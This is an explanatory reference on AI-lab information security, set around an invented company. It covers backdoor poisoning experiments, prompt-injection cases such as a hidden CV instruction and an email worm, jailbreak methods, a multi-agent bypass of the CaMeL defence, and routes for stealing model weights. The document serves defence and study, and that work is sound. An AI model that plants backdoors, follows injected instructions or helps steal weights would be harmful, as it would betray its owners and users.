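# Information security at AI labs and hardware firms, and how it differs from the secure engineering of AI systems

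## Two kinds of security work at an AI company

Information security at an AI company means protecting its models, research, computers and accounts from unauthorized access, and keeping them intact and running. Part of that work concerns the model itself. Engineers build the model and the software around it so that a malicious document or user cannot make the model act against its owner. The rest concerns the company's staff, laptops, buildings and suppliers, and would be necessary even if the model were flawless. People in the field often call both kinds of work "AI security", although a company can do one well and the other badly.

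### An invented lab and what it owns

Northmoor is a fictional company of 300 people that trains a large language model and sells access to it. It needs to protect the model's weights, the training code, the training data, the research notes, the staff accounts, a rented cluster of GPUs (the processors such models run on), a public interface, and some chips it has bought for its own machine room.

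Northmoor's crawler collects web pages and public code, the company licenses some books, and filters remove duplicates and junk. The training code then feeds the text to the model piece by piece. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the code measures the error and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make that error slightly smaller. After months of this on thousands of GPUs, and a shorter round of training on examples of good answers, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities. RAND, a US research organisation, called them the crown jewels of an AI organisation in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, in the hundreds of millions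 of dollars.

The weights are stored as an ordinary file. If Northmoor's model has 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. There is always more than one copy. The training code saves a snapshot every few hours in case a machine fails, the team that tests the model makes another copy, and the machines that answer customers hold more.

Northmoor answers customers by running the trained model to produce outputs, which is called inference. It loads the weights into the memory of the rented GPUs, and customers send text and receive generated text through a public interface, without ever having access to the weights file. Someone who stole the file could run the model without Northmoor, just as users can when a developer publishes its weights. In that case, according to NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, users run inference on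 their own computers, and the developer can neither moderate what they do nor take the copies back.

The research notes record which of several hundred experiments worked and, just as usefully, which failed. A later report by RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and counts them among the most strategically valuable assets in the field. A rival who read Northmoor's notes would not have its model but could build a similar one with less trial and error. Staff accounts are valuable mainly because they give access to everything else. Northmoor did not design the chips it purchased and has no practical way to inspect their internals, so it relies on the care of the firms that designed them.

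### What security protects, and against whom

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means nobody alters things without permission, and availability means services keep running. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each failure. Stealing model weights breaks confidentiality. Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by something such as a particular phrase, breaks integrity. Knocking a data centre offline by flooding it with traffic breaks availability. A single asset can suffer all three failures, since an intruder in Northmoor's storage could copy the weights, change them or delete them.

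Banerjee and Aarne also judge that market incentives already lead companies to protect availability, because outages cost revenue, and that integrity gets too little attention. They wrote their report to argue for more work on integrity, so their ranking deserves some caution. Their reasoning about incentives is still sound, since Northmoor's customers would notice an outage within minutes but might never notice a backdoor.

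To decide how much protection is enough, a company needs a threat model, which is a statement of what it is protecting, from whom, and what that attacker can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *threat modeling* describes it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a piece of data, an application, a host, a system or an environment. Northmoor's threat model for its stored weights might specify a criminal gang that can buy stolen passwords but has nobody inside the company. The same storage would need quite different protection against a foreign intelligence service, which is why RAND grades both attackers and defences on five levels.

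NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Northmoor's includes the public interface, the crawler (which reads whatever strangers publish), 300 laptops, the help desk that resets passwords, the cloud provider's administration console and the low-level software on the chips. It also includes a lot of code that nobody at Northmoor wrote. The Linux kernel alone, the core of the operating system on most servers, has more than 20 million lines.

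### The two definitions

The standard definition of the wider field comes from US law. NIST's *information security* entry defines it as the "protection of information and information systems" from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. The definition is not specific to AI, or even to computers, so it also covers a research notebook left on a train. Company-wide information security here means this protection applied to all of an organisation's information and systems.

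Secure engineering of AI systems is narrower. It means designing, training and deploying a model and its software so that hostile data, inputs or users cannot subvert it. The nearest thing to an official basis is *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), which the British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published with partners from 16 other countries. Its stated aim is AI systems that work as intended, are available when needed and do not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised parties. The agencies single out attacks that ordinary software does not face, including data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data or user feedback, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The guidelines are broader than the definition above because the agencies also ask developers to protect infrastructure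 and vet suppliers.

Taken literally, the legal definition of information security also covers the secure engineering of AI systems, because a model is an information system and tricking it into serving an attacker is unauthorised use. Secure engineering of AI systems is therefore part of information security, and a test is needed to distinguish it from the rest of the field.

### Four questions for telling them apart

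The test below is this reference's own and does not come from any standard.

1. Which asset is at stake?
2. What harm does the company fear: disclosure, alteration or interruption?
3. Who attacks, and what access does that person start with?
4. What must change to stop the attack: the model and its software, or accounts, people, buildings and vendors?

The questions about the asset and the attacker have a precedent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which breaks every AI security problem down into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability (an exploitable weakness). Asking what must change is a way of asking where that weakness lies.

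Protecting a model from poisoned training documents is secure engineering. An attacker who has never had a Northmoor account could publish web pages that pair an odd phrase with insecure computer code. If Northmoor's crawler collects the pages and its filters miss them, the model trains on them, and months later a customer whose prompt contains the phrase gets insecure code in reply. With only a website, the attacker has altered the training data and, through it, the weights. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, another word for weights. Northmoor's invented model is almost forty times larger than the biggest of those, so the number may not carry over, but the result suggests that an attacker need not control much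 of the data. To stop this kind of attack, Northmoor has to filter its data better, record where each document came from, and test the finished model for hidden triggers. Changing the company's passwords would not help, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

Preventing theft by a bribed employee is a job for company-wide information security. For example, an engineer who may read the stored snapshots could accept money from a middleman and copy one to a personal account. The asset is again the weights, but the harm is disclosure, and the attacker starts with a valid login, a badge and the trust of colleagues. The model behaves as intended throughout, so training it against hostile inputs would not have helped. Northmoor has to change who may read the snapshots, how many copies exist, whether a one-terabyte transfer sets off an alarm, and how it vets people before giving them that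 access.

The bribed engineer also shows why the remedy matters most in telling the two kinds of work apart. Lin and colleagues define AI security as a property of an AI system, its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, yet they count malicious insiders among the adversaries. It is hard to see what property of the model would stop an authorised person from copying it, since the weakness is in the permissions and the hiring.

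Some attacks need both kinds of work. Suppose the middleman pays the same engineer to slip poisoned documents into the training data after the filters have run. The harm and the asset are then the same as in the case of the hostile web pages, but the attacker is the insider. Northmoor needs both a rule that no one person can alter the data unobserved and tests that might catch the backdoor if the rule fails. The four questions show that neither team can solve such a problem alone, but they do not determine which team owns it.

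### Where the wider agenda came from

Concern about the company side of security arose partly among people who feared global catastrophes from AI. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser argued in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that states and other attackers would increasingly try to steal intellectual property from leading AI projects. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but did not write on its behalf.) They expected theft to raise the odds that a malicious or careless actor would be the first to deploy a transformative AI system, and to intensify races between developers, leaving less time for safety research and testing. They added in a footnote that even a project with a comfortable lead would more readily pause for long safety checks if it were confident that nobody could steal the technology in the meantime.

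Zabel and Muehlhauser had conventional tasks in mind for security experts: work out who is likely to attack and how, choose defences, estimate how far those can reduce the risk, then build, maintain and audit them. Little of this concerned the model's own behaviour, although they noted that some researchers thought a security specialist's habits of mind useful for aligning AI with human intentions. Their definition of information security was slightly narrower than the legal one, covering unauthorised access and alteration but not disruption, which makes sense given that their main worry was theft. They described a tiny field. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success, and they guessed that organisations working on catastrophic risk, most of them in AI, could use between 3 and 15 such people at the time.

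A follow-up post in May 2022 extended the list of targets from AI projects to their suppliers of chips, software and cloud computing. Suppliers were added because state attackers commonly reach a well-defended customer through a vendor, and because a supplier's own designs are worth stealing, especially for a buyer that export controls bar from getting the finished product. By this reasoning, Northmoor could secure its own offices perfectly and still have its weights stolen through the company that rents it GPUs. It was unclear from the start whether any achievable effort would keep a determined state out, and it still is.

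The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, the central worry here, as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a careful thief leaves few traces and a victim has reasons to keep quiet. The report also mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A company that thought of security only as hardening its models would have had no plan for an attack on its email.

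### One name for both

By 2026 "AI security" had become the usual label for all of this. *AI security*, a 2026 career review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers stolen weights, poisoned data and "jailbroken" models (ones whose safeguards users have bypassed through prompts). Its examples of weight theft range from measuring the physical side effects of a GPU's calculations to an employee copying files to a personal account. It also covers AI systems that might act like a hostile insider, and hardware that could verify compliance with a treaty. 80,000 Hours nevertheless advises that most of the work still resembles conventional information security, and that a security professional can learn the necessary AI faster than an AI specialist can learn security.

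"AI security" used to have a much narrower meaning. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), early work dealt mainly with poisoned data and with inputs that fool image classifiers and similar narrow models. The paper attributes the expansion mostly to general-purpose language models, which turned AI from a component into a platform and made the weights worth stealing. Its definition includes protecting weights, using AI for cyber defence and containing AI agents that may be malicious. Others use the term for AI's place in national security strategy. A draft NIST profile on AI and cyber security, open for comment until January 2026, divides the field differently, with securing the components of AI systems as one focus area alongside defending with AI and thwarting attacks that use it.

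When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score possible projects for the field, developing a standard set of terms ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness. They recommend starting with the confusions that do real damage in regulation and research, but warn against standardising too early, because some disputes over words reflect disagreements about goals.

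## Secure engineering of AI systems

An AI system is software, so its developer has to fix known flaws and limit permissions as for any other program. These practices are not enough for a language model, because its behaviour is learned rather than written and it has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

If Northmoor's billing code charges a customer twice, an engineer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the fault has gone. If its model produces insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, the engineer has no faulty lines to rewrite, because the behaviour is spread across billions of weights set during training. The engineer can only train the model further and test it again. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that many machine-learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security,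 so designing defences is "inherently ad hoc and fallible". Mathematical verification gives strong assurance in avionics and cryptography, but researchers have yet to scale it to large models at an acceptable cost.

Language models lack a firm boundary between instructions and data, and an older flaw in websites shows why this matters. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. On a carelessly built site, a visitor can type a command into the box meant for a name, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the British agency NCSC, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's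 document as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and it predicts the next token from all of them. He gives the example of a recruiting tool that asks a model to score CVs, where an applicant hides an instruction to approve the application in the text of a CV.

### Design

Each tool and data source that designers connect to a model will later give attackers an opening. David C warns that once a model can call a tool, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can do whatever they could do with direct access to that tool. He recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule comes from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If Northmoor sold an email assistant, under this rule the assistant would lose the ability to send files while it read a message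 from a stranger. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, turns some of this into requirements. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Developers must analyse the threats to their systems, and the standard recommends that this analysis cover attacks specific to AI. They must also manage the risk from unused features, such as image input in an application that only handles text.

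### Data

A developer that trains on the public web lets strangers write part of its training data. An attacker can publish pages for a crawler to find. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Vassilev and colleagues describe a basic check against such replacement. The list's publisher includes a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes if the page does, and the downloader checks each page against its hash. This doesn't detect pages that were already malicious when the list was made. Developers have to filter those out, which is very difficult in a large body of text.

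The difficulty of poisoning a model depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier researchers assumed it was a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Because larger models train on more text, poisoning one would then take an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The experiment, which produced the figure of 250 documents in the previous section, was joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with university researchers.

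The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make good use of computing power. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. It also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that learned the association would write normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt and produce gibberish after it. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

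One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues think the likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution of the poison that the extra clean text may cause.

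They then tested another backdoor by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In a third set of experiments they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

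At the same ratio, Northmoor's model would read some 10 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough to backdoor a model of that size, they would make up about one token in 24 million. The main experiment used a crude backdoor, chosen partly because it is easy to measure during training. A subtler one, such as one that makes an agent misbehave only in certain circumstances, might need more examples. The researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, so they did not test whether it would have got past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. Earlier findings on that are inconclusive, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study is good evidence that a developer cannot rely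 on the volume of its data for protection, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could backdoor a commercial model today.

Since a developer may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, ETSI requires a record of where public training data came from. At a minimum, the record should include each page's URL and the date and time of collection. When someone reports a malicious site, the developer can check whether the model trained on data from it.

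### Training and testing

An attacker who misses the web data has later chances. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples and ratings of a model's answers from large numbers of outside workers, any of whom could submit poisoned ones. A company that builds on someone else's model may also inherit a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. (Tampering by suppliers and staff is a matter for supply-chain security.)

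Engineers respond by training models in a separate environment that few accounts can access, and by testing the finished model. The usual tests are poor at finding backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger, which the testers do not know. One proposed alternative is to look for internal features associated with a backdoor. Another is to accept that testing may fail, treat the model as an untrusted component, and design the surrounding application to limit the damage from a bad output.

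Testing for other weaknesses also has limits. A team may spend a few weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, while outsiders have unlimited time after release and can use techniques developed since the test. ETSI recommends independent security testers, and under its standard, developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

### Deployment

Once a model is available to customers, anyone with an account can attack it through prompts. Vassilev and colleagues sort manual jailbreaking methods into two families. One exploits conflicts between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. The other puts the request into a form the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as an uncommon language. Attackers can also search automatically for effective inputs on a model whose weights are public, and some of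 those inputs also work on closed models.

Developers counter this by training the model to refuse, running separate classifiers over its inputs and outputs, and suspending abusive accounts. They also limit how many queries a customer can make, which helps against people trying to copy the model through its answers too. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still judged current models highly vulnerable to hostile prompts and noted that attackers can also target the classifiers.

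Indirect prompt injection, as in the CV example, is a different problem because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The result can be a false summary, a time-wasting task or the disclosure of private files. In one scenario in the NIST taxonomy, an email makes the assistant that reads it send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, much as a computer worm spreads.

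Most defences try to help the model tell its owner's instructions apart from untrusted text. Developers mark untrusted passages, train the model to prioritise those instructions from its owner, or filter out phrases that look like commands. David C thinks the first two are worthwhile because they make attacks harder, but he distrusts filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. All three depend on the model or filter recognising an attack, so none can guarantee that the next attack will fail. He therefore puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

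### CaMeL, a defence outside the model

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described one such safeguard, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of Monday's meeting and send the summary to the finance director, but someone has hidden an instruction in the minutes to send them to an outside address as well.

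1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see the minutes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to fetch the file, have it summarised and send the result to the finance director.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the minutes and stores them under a name. The planning model's program can use that name, but the planning model never reads the contents.
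3. The interpreter passes the minutes to a second, quarantined model, which writes the summary. The hidden instruction may well affect what this model writes, but the model has no tools and cannot send anything.
4. Throughout, the interpreter records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email it checks that record against a security policy, for example that private data may go only to people entitled to read it. According to the news site TechSpot, it can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

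The hidden instruction cannot add a second email, because the plan was complete before any model read the minutes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot create a new one. It can still corrupt the data that flows through the plan, so the finance director might receive a false summary. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address given in the minutes, an attacker could have changed that address, which is why the policies in the fourth step are needed.

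The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data returned by an agent's tools contains attacks. CaMeL did substantially better on it than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's task after that text, or restricting the available tools, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL as a break with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

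The loss comes from having to plan in advance. An assistant told to "do whatever the client's email asks" cannot write its plan without reading the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Other designs make a similar trade-off. According to the abstract of a paper by 11 researchers, quoted in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), the paper's designs work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python has features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow. It proposes a purpose-built language instead.

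A more serious gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They switched off the security policies to test only the separation of plan and data. They then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, having planted a hostile instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. Although every agent worked as designed, the messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

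Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that text from an untrusted source is still treated as untrusted when one agent passes it to another. On a version of AgentDojo extended to teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent figure is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it. Multi-CaMeL made agents less useful, though the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five tested. If that trend continues, the main practical argument against this kind of design will weaken.

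### Operation

Attackers rarely get a prompt injection right the first time, and their failed attempts leave traces. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs, because a run of failed tool calls may mean someone is preparing an attack. Northmoor's staff would also need to know what normal use looks like to tell an attacker from a customer with a badly written script.

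ETSI requires operators to log what users and the system do, and recommends analysing the logs for gradual changes in behaviour, which may be the first visible effect of poisoning. Operators also need a recovery plan and should be able to restore a version known to be good. For a poisoned model, that could mean restoring a snapshot from before the poisoned documents entered training, if the developer kept one and can identify when they entered. The standard's last phase is retirement, when the operator has to securely delete the model's data and configuration.

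### What current guidance covers

The NCSC and CISA guidelines of 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard, EN 304 223, is based on those guidelines and a British government code of practice. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

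ETSI's standard sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal, and marks most of their provisions as requirements. Many of the provisions concern the company more than the model, including those on staff training, access control, suppliers and incident plans. The standard covers poisoned public data in some detail but names indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, so a developer worried about that attack has to rely on general provisions about restricting permissions and withstanding hostile inputs. One provision specifically covers confidential weights and calls for proportionate protection.

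The NIST taxonomy is much stronger on prompt injection. It describes the techniques, the harms and the known weaknesses of each defence. It concentrates on attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, so its subject is close to secure engineering as defined here. It is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The March 2025 edition (Vassilev et al.) is final, but NIST's page for it has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error in the index of attacks.

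Two further NIST projects should eventually turn such knowledge into instructions, but both are unfinished. One is the draft profile mentioned in the previous section, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and the *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In August, the related publications listed for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still included the profile only as a draft.

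The other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's large catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST proposes five: adapting a generative assistant, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI. NIST originally aimed to issue the first for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. On 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. The page's title dates from that day and, like the profile's new name, follows the wording in an executive order of 29 September, which requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

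The delay matters most for agents, which can do the most harm when an injection succeeds. NIST plans two overlays for them but has not released a public draft of either, and the taxonomy's section on agents is two paragraphs long.

### Where secure engineering stops

RAND's 2024 list of ways attackers could steal a model's weights leaves out data poisoning and includes prompt injection only when it leads to code execution, meaning that the attacker can run commands of their choosing on a machine. These omissions make sense because the list covers only theft. Poisoning changes the weights without giving the attacker a copy, and a prompt injection that makes an assistant forward a customer's private emails harms the customer without giving anyone the model.

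Code execution adds risk because it can give an AI agent access to whatever its machine can reach. Suppose a Northmoor researcher uses an agent to fix bugs, and the agent reads a bug report that a stranger posted publicly. If the agent can run commands on a computer with access to the stored snapshots, a hostile instruction in the report could lead to theft of the weights. A design like CaMeL might stop the instruction from altering the agent's plan. Northmoor could also prevent the theft without changing the model, by running the agent under an account that cannot read the snapshots.

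## Attackers, routes of attack and security levels

A restricted account would keep that agent away from the snapshots, but it would not stop a burglar, and it might not stop a foreign intelligence service. How much more protection Northmoor needs depends on who it expects to attack it. The field's shared vocabulary for this comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), which grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should stop attackers of the same grade or lower.

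At the time, AI companies had begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more capable models. Some of these policies named the attackers a company meant to keep out, but none had concrete plans for doing so. The two scales gave companies and governments a common way to discuss this gap. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the attacker grades to research knowledge.

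### Five grades of attacker

Each grade describes an operation by its people, time, budget and starting position. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Effort roughly comparable to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist spends a weekend trying leaked passwords on Northmoor's staff accounts |
| OC2 | One capable professional with their own hacking tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker sends Northmoor's engineers links to a fake login page |
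| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A ransomware gang, or an engineer who takes a bribe |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and the resources of a state, one year, up to $10 million | An intelligence service has Northmoor on its long list of targets for the year |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The same service makes Northmoor's weights one of its few top priorities |

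The grades apply to operations rather than organisations. An operation by a skilled gang counts as OC2 if the gang attacks at random or makes little effort. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so naming a country in a threat model does not determine the grade.

OC3 covers both dishonest employees and hacking gangs of ten people. An employee has far less money and hacking skill than a gang, but already has a badge and a login. Nevo and colleagues group the two because they cost about as much to defend against, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. As a result, insiders enter the threat model only at SL3. A company could reach SL2 with good protection against outside hackers but very little to stop one of its own researchers from copying the weights. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at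 SL2.

### Five levels of protection

RAND words its definitions more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations.

Each level has a benchmark, which lists the measures that the researchers estimate to be the minimum for that level, including all those from lower levels. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, standard commercial security products and basic staff training. At SL2 the company keeps the weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use of them, and has outsiders review its security. At SL3 the company gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to work through software that hinders copying.

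From SL4 on, the company builds its most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software alone. At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because strong attackers hold many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to both the maker and the wider security community. An attacker with two zero-days may get stuck after one or two layers, but one with fifty can probably keep going.

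### How RAND set the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

From these interviews and the published literature, the team listed 38 attack vectors, distinct routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. It generally included a route if it could find a real case of someone using it successfully. For a few new or secret methods, it relied on what the experts said.

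The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed by each route. They saw the draft scores, objected to some, and argued about them in workshops. Scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 protections. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

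The scores help decide where each defence belongs, which is the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the route the defence blocks. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. On these estimates, a lone hacker would probably fail to bribe someone inside Northmoor, and a crime syndicate would probably succeed. Defences against bribery therefore belong in SL3, where the benchmark introduces an insider threat programme and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. A company aiming for SL2 can leave both out.

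The team did not always follow the rule. Social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) scores 3 even for amateurs, so the rule would put every defence against it in SL1. Multi-factor authentication does appear there, but hardware security keys, which resist fake login pages, first appear in SL2. Nevo and colleagues say they adjusted the benchmarks on expert advice, partly because measures interact.

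### The 38 routes

RAND sorts the routes into nine categories. The last three columns of the table count routes using RAND's scores, with each route counted under the weakest attacker who scores above 1.

| Category | Routes | Open to one person (OC1 or OC2) | From OC3 | Only from OC4 or OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
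| Undermining access control | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-specific | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 15 | 14 | 9 |

The first four categories cover ordinary hacking. An attacker runs unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw. The flaw may be an old one that the victim has not patched, a known one without a complete patch, a single zero-day, or one of a large stock of zero-days. Old, unpatched flaws are common even at security companies. The attack on LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a patch for it had been available for more than two years.

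Attackers compromise credentials by tricking people, guessing passwords, finding passwords left exposed, or using one stolen login to obtain others. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, used such methods to get into Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia.

Attackers can undermine access control itself, for instance by breaking its encryption, exploiting a bug in it or deliberately building in a weakness. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and had it weaken its products. Bypassing access control is easier, because the attacker only has to find a badly configured system, a less protected copy of the data or a second, weaker way to log in.

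Physical access is the largest category, ranging from planting a rigged device (a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer) to fooling door controls, an armed break-in or a military takeover. The hard-to-reach category includes wiretaps, crossing into networks with no outside connection, and side channels, such as the faint emissions of a working computer. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, leverage over the whole organisation, and access the organisation has approved. Supply-chain attackers come in through services and equipment, outside code that the company builds into its own, or vendors who hold its information.

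Two of the five AI-specific routes are familiar problems in AI software: bugs in machine-learning tools and tampering with components that developers download. The other three work through the model. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the model run code, recover its parameters from its answers (model extraction), or train another model on its outputs (distillation).

Even if Northmoor made its model and surrounding software completely resistant to hostile inputs, it would still face the 33 routes that are not specific to AI. This is good evidence that most ways of stealing weights would also work on any other valuable file, and that company-wide information security has to deal with them.

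The number of routes doesn't show how the risk or the work is divided, because some routes are much broader or likelier than others. RAND lists an armed break-in and a military takeover separately but counts every way of tricking staff as one route. Prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 for likelihood when the attacker is an amateur, whereas a military takeover scores 1 even for OC4. The list also leaves out poisoning, which many secure engineers work on.

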